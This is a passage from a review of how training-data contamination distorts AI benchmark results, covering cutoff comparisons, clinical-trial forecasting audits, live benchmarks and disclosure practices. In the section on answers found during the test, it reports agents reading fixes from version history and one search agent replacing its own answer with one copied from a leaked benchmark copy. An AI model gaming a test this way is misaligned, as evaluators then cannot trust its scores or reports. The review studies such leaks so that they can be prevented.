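Suppose the later model scores 80% and the earlier one 65% on tasks from between the cutoffs, but 62% and 60% on tasks from after both cutoffs. The later model's lead falls from 15 points to 2, so the statistic is 13 points, as we would expect from recall. Because both models answer the same tasks, a change in difficulty that affects them equally cancels out, as it does in difference-in-differences.

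The effect of recency doesn't always cancel out. Suppose two otherwise equal models have cutoffs six months apart, and each loses one point for every month between its cutoff and the task. On a task dated two months after the earlier cutoff, the earlier model has lost two points and the later model none, so the later model leads by two. On any task after both cutoffs, it leads by six. The statistic is negative even though neither model recalled anything. If the loss instead levels off after a few months, the lead disappears on the newest tasks and the statistic is positive, again without recall.

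### A field that records the outcome

Fezzi's audit covers 675 Phase 3 cancer trials from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov that started after 2015 and had posted results. Sponsors completed 509 and stopped 166. Four models read a description of each trial's design, without its title or registry number, and estimated the probability that the trial would be completed. Claude Opus 5.5 has a stated cutoff of June 2026, Gemini 3.6 Flash of March 2026 and GPT-5.5 of 1 December 2025. DeepSeek states none for V4.1 Flash. Claude ranked the trials best, with an AUC of 0.923, followed by GPT-5.5 (0.874), Gemini (0.868) and DeepSeek (0.767).

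Part of this skill came from the enrolment field in the description, which revealed the outcome. Once a trial ends, the registry shows how many patients actually joined, so the figure for a stopped trial counts only those who joined before it stopped. Median enrolment was 96 patients in stopped trials and 296 in completed ones.

The registry keeps every earlier version of each record, so Fezzi could look up how many patients each sponsor had originally planned to enrol. Planned enrolment alone ranked the trials slightly worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.455. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment reached an AUC of 0.755, higher than the 0.716 reached by a set of decision trees that used many design fields. Without actual enrolment, the decision trees' AUC fell to 0.556.

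The language models lost only 0.024 to 0.051 when Fezzi withheld enrolment, so they had some other source of information. That source could have been an understanding of trial design or memory of the trials.

### Asking models which trials they recognise

Fezzi tested directly for memory by showing the models each trial's design without its title, registry number or enrolment. The models had to say whether they recognised the trial and, if so, give its registry number and outcome.

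| Model | Claimed to recognise the trial | Gave its exact registry number | Recalled outcomes that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 69% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 63% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91% | 43% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 46% | 72% |

A registry number has eight digits, so a model can't work it out from a description of the design, and giving the exact number is strong evidence that the model remembers the trial. A model's claim to recognise a trial is very weak evidence, since DeepSeek claimed to recognise almost every trial but gave the right number for fewer than half. The share of trials with an exact number is a lower bound on the share the model remembers, because it can remember a trial without remembering its number.

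*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar problem when models compared pairs of names and chose the one they recognised better. Each model's choices correlated at about 0.6 with how widely known the names were among all the models tested, but hardly at all with what that model had shown it knew. The models almost never preferred an invented name to one they knew, so their claims contained some information.

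Invented or missing items can therefore make recognition claims more useful by showing how often a model answers yes when there is nothing to recognise. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) included such controls in a probe on a life-science benchmark of pairs with a recorded stage of clinical development. Models claimed to recognise 73.4% of the benchmark's pairs, 37.5% of real pairs that had not reached clinical development, and 6.3% of pairs that were absent from the records. The last two groups had only 32 pairs each. Fezzi's probe had no such controls, so it can't show how often the models would claim to recognise a trial that never existed.

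About 75% of the trials in Fezzi's probe ran to completion, so DeepSeek's 72% accuracy in recalling outcomes is no better than always answering "completed". The recalled outcomes still ranked the trials with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.82, so the models did remember something, though often wrongly. Of the trials that Claude recalled as stopped, 30% had been completed, as had 53% of those that DeepSeek recalled as stopped.

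How much this memory helped the forecasts is less clear. Without enrolment, Claude's AUC was 0.919 on trials whose number it knew and 0.849 on the others, but well-known trials may also be easier to judge. DeepSeek's AUC was almost the same on both groups. When the models saw only a trial's number and title and were invited to use what they remembered, each came within 0.016 of its AUC with the design fields. So the design details added nothing measurable once a model knew which trial it was.

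### Splitting by the wrong date

A common check for memorisation is to sort trials by the date the registry posted their results and see whether models do worse on the newest group. On Fezzi's data, with enrolment included, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini did worse on trials with results from 2025 onward than on those with results up to 2022, while DeepSeek did slightly better. The decision trees, which can't remember any trial's outcome, fell much further than any language model, from 0.789 to 0.550. This seems to clear the language models of memorisation, since it could mean that the newer trials were harder and the language models coped with them through skill.

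That conclusion is wrong, first because the trials in the newest group were not new to the models. All of them had finished collecting data on their main outcome by 16 December 2025, before Claude's cutoff. Only 4 of the 137 trials first appeared in the registry as completed or stopped after that cutoff. Claude gave the exact registry number for 66% of the group, almost the same share as for the whole set.

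The decision trees' performance also fell for a reason unrelated to difficulty. Results appear about a year after a trial ends, so the trials with the oldest results include many that stopped early, after enrolling few patients. In that group, stopped trials enrolled a median of 63 patients and completed trials 311. In the newest group, the stopped trials had run for longer and enrolled a median of 358 patients, against 228.5 for completed trials. Low enrolment no longer revealed the outcome, and the trees lost most of their skill. A model that can't memorise is therefore a poor check on difficulty if it relies on a leak that changes over time.

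Claude's AUC without enrolment changed little across the three groups (0.915, 0.887 and 0.886). This would be evidence against memorisation only if at least one group came after the cutoff.

Choosing the right date often leaves few tasks. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* split its share forecasts by the end of each forecast period because, at a twelve-month horizon, splitting by the start would have left at most two forecast months after the cutoff. The researchers acknowledge that this looser split can't rule out leakage.

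### Trials that ended after the cutoff

Fezzi then collected 136 cancer trials whose registry status first changed to completed or stopped on or after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's cutoff. Each prompt used the last version of the record before that change, again without enrolment. All four models did much worse.

| Model | AUC on the 675 earlier trials | AUC on the 136 later trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 |
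| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 |

Claude and GPT-5.5 remained clearly better than guessing, while the intervals for Gemini and DeepSeek included 0.5. Claude outperformed the decision trees by 0.156, but the interval for that difference just included zero.

The fall could come from models not having memorized the later trials' outcomes or from those trials being harder to predict, and the two sets do differ. All the earlier trials had posted results, while many of the later ones had not. Sponsors also stop trials for reasons that can't be predicted from the design. Nine trials in the later set stopped from July 2026 on, and the stated reason was an interim analysis of the data for only one of them. For the others, it was the sponsor's decision, funding, recruitment or the drug supply.

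### Where Claude's lead was largest

The window tests compare models on these later trials. The 43 trials that ended on or after 1 July 2026 came after every stated cutoff, so they serve as the group that no model could have been trained on.

| Comparison | Trials only the first model could have seen | Lead on those trials | Lead on the 43 trials neither could have seen | Window statistic (95% interval) |
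|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 over GPT-5.5 | 93 | +0.010 | +0.237 | −0.227 (−0.447 to −0.042) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 over Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43 | +0.074 | +0.302 | −0.228 (−0.468 to +0.013) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash over GPT-5.5 | 50 | −0.122 | −0.065 | −0.057 (−0.254 to +0.154) |

If Claude led GPT-5.5 because it remembered outcomes, its lead should have been largest on the 93 trials that ended between the two cutoffs, since only Claude's training text could have reported those outcomes. But the two models scored almost the same on those trials, with AUCs of 0.679 for Claude and 0.668 for GPT-5.5. Claude pulled ahead on the trials whose outcomes neither model could have seen, which suggests that its lead did not come from recall.

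The evidence is weak because only nine of those 43 trials stopped. Pairing each of them with the 34 completed trials gives only 306 pairs for calculating the AUC. Each stopped trial appears in 34 of the pairs, or a ninth of them, so one trial can move the AUC by up to 0.11. Claude's lead of 0.237 is about what it would gain by ranking two stopped trials at the very bottom that GPT-5.5 ranked at the very top. All three comparisons also use the same 43 trials as their reference, so they don't independently confirm one another.

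A clearly negative statistic is also odd in itself, because if neither model remembered anything and nothing else changed, the lead would be about the same in both groups and the statistic would be close to zero. For similar comparisons with a control model, Zhang and Stadie interpret a significantly negative estimate as a sign that the control failed or that leaked text misled the model. Chance is a likely explanation here. Recency could also contribute, because GPT-5.5's knowledge is about six months older than Claude's for tasks after both cutoffs, but the difference is smaller for tasks from the months just after GPT-5.5's cutoff.

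Two other problems could make recall harder to detect. Models know little about the last months before their cutoffs, so Claude may have seen few of the 93 outcomes. The registry can also be slow to record that a trial has ended. 27 of the 136 later trials had finished collecting data on their main outcome before 2024, so news of some outcomes may also have reached GPT-5.5's training text. The models ranked in the same order on a stricter set without such old trials.

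Fezzi draws the suitably narrow conclusion that remembered outcomes don't seem to explain the differences between the models, although the models do remember many trials. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels the effect of any memory they share, so a window test can't detect it.

### Models from one family

Claude and GPT-5.5 differ in far more than their cutoffs. A cleaner comparison would use models with the same design and training method whose training text ends in different years. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, did this with two series of models, ChronoGPT by He and colleagues and DatedGPT by Yan, Tang and colleagues. They gave each model only the name of a quarter and asked whether US economic growth had been above or below 2%. They then compared versions with adjacent cutoffs on the quarters whose figures came out between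 those cutoffs.

The later version did better in only two of five comparisons. Each comparison had just 16 to 20 quarters, and the 95% intervals for the difference in AUC were between 0.61 and 1.08 wide. AUC runs from 0 to 1, so these results give almost no evidence about whether these small models remember growth figures.

In the study by Arunkumar and colleagues, a ChronoGPT version trained on text up to 2011 scored an AUC of about 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, which it could not have read about. It had presumably learned that growth tends to be strong in some kinds of period or quarter. Compared with the usual baseline of 0.5, its score would have been mistaken for evidence of memory. The study therefore compared seven modern open models with date-limited models on the same quarters. The modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, while ChronoGPT scored 0.48 when each quarter was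 given to a version trained only up to the previous year. Six of the seven leads were significant. But when the modern models were compared with the 2024 version of ChronoGPT, which is also small and could have seen every figure, no lead remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

### A case where the lead follows the cutoff

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* reports the opposite pattern on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. GPT-5.1's training text ended in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's ended around the end of that year. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have seen, DeepSeek scored about 0.23 and GPT-5.1 about 0.21. DeepSeek therefore led by 0.068 when only it could have seen the answers and trailed by about 0.02 when neither could,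 which gives a window statistic of roughly 0.09.

The paper calls this strong evidence of leakage, but it gives no sample size or margin of error for the comparison. The comparison also doesn't rule out recency as an explanation. The paper argues that both models' cutoffs were one to three months from the questions, but GPT-5.1's training text ended before the questions resolved, while DeepSeek's included the news leading up to them. The paper also gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another.

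As a second check, Metaculus users' forecasts from the first two weeks of each question had a Brier score of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, so the newer questions were only slightly harder for people. The models' average rose from 0.11 to 0.24. But people were reading the news at the time and the models were not, so part of the models' decline could come from outdated knowledge.

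The difference from Fezzi's result may come from how much people write about the events. In the same study, the gap between older and newer questions was 0.111 for geopolitics and 0.010 for business figures, and the amount written about the end of a cancer trial is usually closer to that for business figures. The financial study *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) also found no sign of recall. It measured how closely models' sentiment ratings matched share-price reactions to company announcements. DeepSeek's correlation rose from 0.17 before its cutoff to 0.27 after it, and the average for five control models rose by the same amount over the same months.

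### Sorting questions by which model could have seen them

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) collected 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket. That many questions allow a far more precise window test than the cancer trials do. They sorted the questions for two pairs of Claude models.

| Pair, with stated cutoffs | Both could have seen | Only the newer could have seen | Neither could have seen |
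|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (July 2025) and Sonnet 4.6 (January 2026) | 1,150 | 480 | 664 |
| Opus 4.1 (March 2025) and Opus 4.6 (August 2025) | 1,498 | 51 | 1,450 |

The middle group for the Opus pair is small because the researchers left out most of the first half of 2025, which covers much of the time between the two cutoffs. They report the number of questions in each group but not the models' scores on them. Their main comparison treats all questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025 as unseen, although about 42% of those that both Sonnet models answered resolved before Sonnet 4.6's cutoff.

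Even with this possible advantage, Sonnet 4.6 had a Brier score 0.004 worse than its predecessor's, with an interval from 0.004 better to 0.011 worse. If it gained much from recall on the 480 questions, it must have lost about as much on the rest. Scoring the groups separately would show whether this happened. If scores vary as much within the groups as they do overall, the margin of error on the window statistic would be about 0.015.

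Li and colleagues do see a sign of memorisation in the results on heavily traded questions, which usually concern prominent events. On older questions, the Claude models did at least as well on the most traded third as on the least traded third, but on newer questions they did worse on the most traded third. However, Qwen2.5-32B showed the same reversal, and Li and colleagues count both the older and newer questions as unseen by that model because its training ended around October 2023. Unless many of the older questions resolved before then, the reversal can arise without any memory of outcomes.

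### How seen questions change a ranking

If models differ in how many answers they could have seen, their ranking partly reflects how late their cutoffs are. In Chi and colleagues' forecasting benchmark, GPT-5.4 ranked first of the six main models without search when every model answered all 120 questions, but last after the researchers applied their exclusion rule. Gemini 3 Pro lost less than a point and moved from joint second to first.

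This removal makes the ranking cleaner but less fair, because the models no longer answer the same questions. GPT-5.4 was scored on 55 questions and Gemini 3 Pro on 108, and the questions used only for Gemini may have been easier. Scoring every model only on questions that came after all the cutoffs would avoid this, but would leave at most 55.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) ranked fifteen models on the probabilities they gave for 208 questions from the betting site Manifold. It then ranked them again on 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, later than every model's cutoff. Of these, 48 came from the original set and 46 were new. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.532, where 1 would mean the same order. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and GPT-5.4 Mini from sixth to thirteenth. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, rose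 from fourteenth to sixth.

The gap between large commercial models and small local ones also narrowed on the unseen questions. The local models' average forecast had a Brier score 35.8% worse than the commercial models' average on the full set, but only 8.9% worse on the unseen questions. Douven concludes that much of the commercial models' apparent advantage came from outcomes in their training data.

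Harder questions or outdated model knowledge could also explain the scores behind those percentages. The commercial models' Brier score worsened from 0.254 to 0.312, while the local models' score barely changed, from 0.345 to 0.340. Always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25, so the local models had no skill to lose in either case. Douven also found a 13.4% gap on the 48 original questions alone, and takes this as confirmation that contamination caused the change. This rules out the 46 added questions as the cause, but the 48 are still newer than the rest and could be harder.

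The reshuffled ranking is even harder to interpret. On the 94 unseen questions, the average of all fifteen models' forecasts had an AUC of 0.498, no better than guessing. When most models perform near chance, their order depends mostly on luck, so any 94 questions would reshuffle them to some extent. Ranking the models on many random draws of 94 older questions would show how much reshuffling to expect without a change of date. Douven cautions that 94 questions are too few for a stable ranking and recommends at least 200 to 300.

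## Tests on tasks from after release

Tests on tasks from between a model's training cutoff and its release depend on a cutoff date that outsiders have to take on trust. Tasks from after release mostly avoid this problem, because a model cannot have trained on them unless its developer updated it after release. They are also closest to what users need, because they are new to the model.

The guarantee covers only what the model learned before its release. It fails if the developer has since changed the model, or if the model can look up the answer during the test. The model's knowledge can also still go out of date.

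### Collecting tasks as they appear

A live benchmark keeps adding tasks and records a date for each one. An evaluator tests a model only on tasks dated after its release, so a task from May 2026 can be used for GPT-5.5 but not for Claude Fable 5.1. To rank the two fairly, the evaluator can use only tasks from after both releases.

Organisers usually test models on bug fixes, programming contests and clinical trials after the answers exist, but in a forecasting contest the model answers first. In *FutureEval*, staff at the forecasting site Metaculus give major models a fixed prompt on most of the site's open questions and score the forecasts as the questions resolve. The outcome can't leak into these forecasts, even if the developer misstated the cutoff or the model searched the web. The site's main tournament for forecasting programs runs for four months, and a smaller one starts every two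 weeks for developers who want faster results.

### How quickly new tasks run out

Several leading models have cutoffs in mid-2026, so few months of new tasks exist for them. The table shows the number of months available on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Training cutoff | Release | Months since cutoff | Months since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 12 | 7 |
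| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 5 | 3 |

Live-kBench, the benchmark of Linux kernel crashes, gained 534 bugs over 19 months, or about 28 a month. At that rate, an evaluator would have about 84 bugs from the three months since Claude Fable 5.1's release. If the model fixed half of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 points. After seven months, with almost 200 bugs, the margin would still be about 7 points, and the developer may have released a successor by then.

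Checking the tasks reduces the number further. In October 2026, Fezzi found 243 Phase 3 trials whose registry status had first changed to completed or stopped since 1 December 2025, and 65 since 1 July 2026. Removing the trials that were not about cancer and those already in the older dataset left 136 of the 243 and 43 of the 65.

A set of new tasks also goes out of date as models with later training cutoffs are released. In January 2026, the programming benchmark SWE-bench-Live had 801 tasks from the previous year, all of which predate Claude Fable 5.1's cutoff five months later. Organisers therefore have to keep collecting tasks just to maintain the number from after the latest cutoff.

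Testing on new tasks can change a study's conclusion even when the study isn't about memorisation. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested ten techniques for improving the quality of code that models write, such as having a model revise its program after an automatic check. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems that Kadam considers probably contaminated, almost every technique made the two strongest models solve fewer problems, by up to 9.94 points. On contests held after every model's cutoff, no technique changed the share of correct programs by more than the margin of error. Memorisation could explain the difference, because a model that remembers a correct solution can only make it worse by revising it. But the models also scored close to the maximum on HumanEval+, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise.

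### One name, several models

The model that a developer provides under a name such as "gemini-3.5-flash" can change. When Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash in October 2026, Google's service answered with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Fezzi had saved the version name returned with each answer, so the audit reports the scores under the right model. Otherwise, it would have reported them under the wrong model, possibly with the wrong cutoff. Google states a March 2026 cutoff for 3.6 Flash, so that model's training text could include reports of a trial that ended in February, even if the trial was new to 3.5 Flash.

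A developer can also train a model further and keep its name. Tasks that appeared between the original release and the later training could then be in its training text. Evaluators can avoid this by requesting a dated snapshot, such as those OpenAI offers, instead of the general name.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well models distinguish real references to scientific papers from invented ones. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger ran two Claude models, under the same names, on the same references in May and September 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the real papers as invented in May and 15.4% in September. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 12.7% to 16.1%. These changes were larger than the effect of the papers' dates, since each model's rate in the May run differed by less than a percentage point between papers from 2021–2023 and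 papers from 2024–2025.

The cause is unclear. The researchers reached the Claude models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models, and mostly used model names that don't specify a fixed version. The model, its settings or the service could have changed. Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing old and new tasks within the same few days, as the researchers did for the comparison across dates.

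### Answers found during the test

A model with tools can find a task's answer while working on it, which Angulo and colleagues call acquired contamination. This can happen even without an internet connection. A programming task gives the model a project as it stood before a bug was fixed, but the project's folder usually includes its version history, a record of every change. If the evaluator has not removed the later entries, the model can read the fix there. Solutions can also remain in configuration files or leftovers from an earlier run. Angulo and colleagues cite work in which agents scored lower once evaluators blocked access to later changes.

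The other common route is web search. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on three benchmarks. They checked whether the agents' search results included copies of the benchmark questions on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

| Benchmark | Questions | Share with a copy in the search results |
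|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 2,500 | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 4,326 | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions, each asked four times) | 448 | 1.9% to 4.2% |

On one question, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of the benchmark and gave that instead. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents did better on the questions with copies online, but those questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If accuracy falls by 15 points on 3.4% of the questions, the score on the whole benchmark falls by only half a point. That is a small part of the gain from searching, which roughly tripled one agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam.

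Sites other than Hugging Face have copies of the questions too, so Han and colleagues also limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell but stayed well above the scores without search. The drop is hard to interpret because the filter removes useful recent pages as well as copies, and lets through pages whose date it can't determine. Results also depend on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

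A web page can help a model answer a test question without stating the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes links that reveal a benchmark's name or a question's number, pages that reveal the question's context, and pages that contain both question and answer. Counting only pages with both question and answer underestimates contamination.

Once a benchmark's answers are online, a model with web access may find them during testing, even if the benchmark was published after the model's release. The benchmark's developers cannot guarantee that a score is unaffected, because that depends on which tools the evaluator allowed and how the model used them. Angulo and colleagues recommend switching off the network, removing leftover answers and reading the transcripts. They don't count an instruction not to look for answers as a safeguard, because it works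 only if the model obeys it.

### Laws that changed after training

Even with no network access and a fixed version, a model may score low on new tasks either because it lacks a skill or because it lacks a fact that did not exist when its training ended. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (*Asking For An Old Friend*, 2026) tried to separate these two causes using German laws that changed after 1 November 2024.

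The researchers had a model write legal cases in which the old and new versions of a law lead to different results. Three legal reviewers discarded faulty questions, including any where both versions gave the same result, and kept 115. In one case, a landlord ends a tenancy in February 2025 and the tenant objects by email. Until the end of 2024 the objection needed a handwritten signature, but under the amended law an email is enough. Changes to a law usually become public some time before they take effect, so a few of them may have been in the models' training text.

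Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers. The table gives the share of answers with the right outcome and the share with full marks for legal reasoning. "Dated laws" means that software picked out the date in the question and supplied only the versions of the law in force on that date.

| Model and help | Right outcome | Full marks for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, no help | 40% | 0% |
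| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 3% |
| ChatGPT-5.1, dated laws | 83% | 46% to 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, no help | 24% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, dated laws | 83% to 87% | 50% to 51% |

Many of the questions ask whether something was lawful, so guessing would often give the right outcome, while a model that applied the old law perfectly would be wrong every time. ChatGPT-5.1 got 40% of the outcomes right, which is between what those two approaches would score. None of its answers earned full marks for reasoning, so most of its right outcomes probably came from luck or faulty arguments. Some answers did earn partial marks, and its average mark for reasoning was about 0.2 out of 1. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times.

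Supplying the right law raised ChatGPT-5.1's outcome score by 43 points, so missing knowledge caused much of its failure. The models still earned full marks for reasoning on only about half the questions. They fell short on the other half partly because they lacked skill, and partly because the software supplied the wrong section of the law or the grader was strict.

The gain from supplying the law overstates the effect of the training cutoff, because models evidently don't remember the wording of many laws, new or old. On 113 questions that required an older version of a law, mostly one in force long before training ended, supplying dated laws raised Claude Opus 4.5's outcomes from 35% to 81%. To measure the cutoff's own effect, an evaluator would have to supply the law for matching questions from before and after the cutoff and compare the gains.

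Web search was a less reliable remedy. On the questions about older law, models with web search scored about 0.2 points out of 1 higher on cases from after October 2014 than on earlier ones. Prior and colleagues suggest that search engines favour current versions of a law, which are wrong for an old case.

### New papers mistaken for invented ones

Outdated knowledge can also make a cautious model wrong. Besides their main set of references, Kim and colleagues tested models on 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and 148 invented ones. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the real papers from 2021–2023 as fabricated, and 75.9% of the newer ones. Eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the newer papers, seemingly because they treat unfamiliar papers as invented.

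The two Claude models, which had the latest cutoffs, barely got worse. They may be better at judging papers they don't know, or they may have read these papers in training. Kim and colleagues found some evidence for the first explanation in Claude Opus 4.7, but they treat the whole pattern as preliminary. Reminding models of their cutoff reduced the false accusations, mainly because the models more often declined to give a verdict.

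With up to five database lookups per reference, GPT-5.1 caught 96.7% of the invented papers in the main set, up from 83.7% without lookups, but it also wrongly flagged 47.8% of the real ones, up from 41.1%. It tended to treat a paper as invented if any one database lacked it, and databases are slow to add recent papers. A model would do better to flag a paper only if every database lacks it. Retrieval therefore makes up for missing knowledge only if the source is up to date and the model interprets missing records sensibly.

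### Forecasts made before the event

For its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared 173 forecasting programs (bots) on 297 questions that resolved between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the next round. The table shows how a team of the best bots scored against the professionals in each season. Zero means equal performance, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

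| Season | Score of the bot team against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was tiny compared with how much scores varied between questions (p = 0.935). This doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good, but the bots had almost closed a 20-point gap in about a year. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

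The bots answered before the outcomes occurred, so memorisation cannot explain the improvement. Better models are one likely cause, but the bots also include search tools and other software, and the questions change every season. A team's score also depends on which bots are in it. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. If the organisers choose the ten best bots by their results on the same questions, some of the ten will have been chosen because they were lucky.

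Even when no answers have leaked, a model can score well without forecasting well itself. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the strongest models had probably caught up with the best human forecasters on the benchmark. But ForecastBench's market questions include the current price on a betting site, which is itself a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the forecasters with those prices. By 11 August, 527 forecasters had taken part, and 442 of those with enough resolved questions had scored worse than the price. None had beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested, though the correction is strict and could miss a forecaster that is slightly better than the market. A model could therefore outperform most of the field by copying the price, so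 a high score on these questions is weak evidence of its own judgment.

### Problems that nobody had solved

In mathematics, an evaluator can ask a model for a proof or an object that nobody has found. Epoch AI's benchmark *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of such problems, each with a program that checks proposed solutions. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and columns in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Finding one is very hard, but a program can check a candidate by comparing its rows. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that the benchmark also ranks problems by importance, using mathematicians' opinions, because solving a minor problem is weaker evidence of ability than solving a major one.

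Another approach uses problems that models have not seen before. In June 2026, Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported that the best model solved six of ten such problems in a test called First Proof, fewer than top mathematicians could. Progress since then has been very fast. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

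A model cannot have memorised a proof that did not exist, but a problem listed as open may already have been solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, and their status changed only because someone had found or checked the old proof. The task date for such a problem is the date of its first solution, wherever it appeared, because a model that "solves" the problem may be recalling an obscure paper.

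Unpublished work is harder to check for, because ideas can reach a model's developers or its training data before they reach the public, and publication dates would not reveal this. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says that the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the two months before could not have influenced its model. The proof is correct whoever deserves the credit, but the dispute matters to anyone who uses the result as a test.

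Reports of a model's successes should also include the number of problems it was given. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines 372 results on open problems that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it reported results for roughly 9% of them. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%, so it completely solved about 6% of all the problems. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so readers can't tell how much mathematical guidance the model received for the others.

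### What a score should disclose

A reader who sees only a model's name and score cannot check for any of these problems. Angulo and colleagues propose publishing a short form with each score. The form records the scores on different groups of tasks, the testing software and number of attempts, the steps taken against each kind of contamination, and whether anyone can generate new tasks of the same kind. For contamination, the person reporting can enter "unknown", ideally stating whether nobody outside the company could check, nobody did check, or the developer is keeping the information confidential.

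To see how much of this evaluators already disclose, they collected 41 documents, 21 from seven organisations and 20 from research papers on evaluation. Two outside coders read them, using the first ability score in the main text of each. They excluded three, leaving 38. The table gives the share of documents that disclosed each item fully and the share that mentioned it at all.

| Item | Fully disclosed | At least mentioned |
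|---|---|---|
| Scores for separate groups of tasks | 39% | 58% |
| Testing software, attempts and other effort | 13% | 92% |
| Whether the tasks were in the training text | 5% | 21% |
| Whether the outcomes came before the cutoff | 8% | 16% |
| Whether the model could find answers during the test | 5% | 38% |
| How to generate new tasks | 11% | 50% |

The row on answers found during a test covers only the 21 documents where the model had some way to find answers, so the 5% is one document. No document covered all the kinds of contamination. Many mentions were of little use. For example, a document that gave a training cutoff without comparing it with the task dates counted only as a mention.

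The exact percentages are uncertain because the two coders often disagreed. The kappa for their agreement on individual items was between 0.00 and 0.35, whereas one coder who coded some documents twice agreed with their own earlier coding at a kappa of 0.84. The two coders disagreed most about whether an item applied to a document. They mostly agreed that certain items were absent, because almost nobody reported them, so the low overall level of disclosure is better supported than any single percentage.

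Dated tests need some details that this form does not cover, and Fezzi's audit provides most of them. A useful entry for GPT-5.5 would give the snapshot's date, 23 April 2026, and the dates it was run, 12 to 16 October 2026. It would also include the source for the training cutoff, the event used to date each trial, and a separate count of trials from after the model's release.
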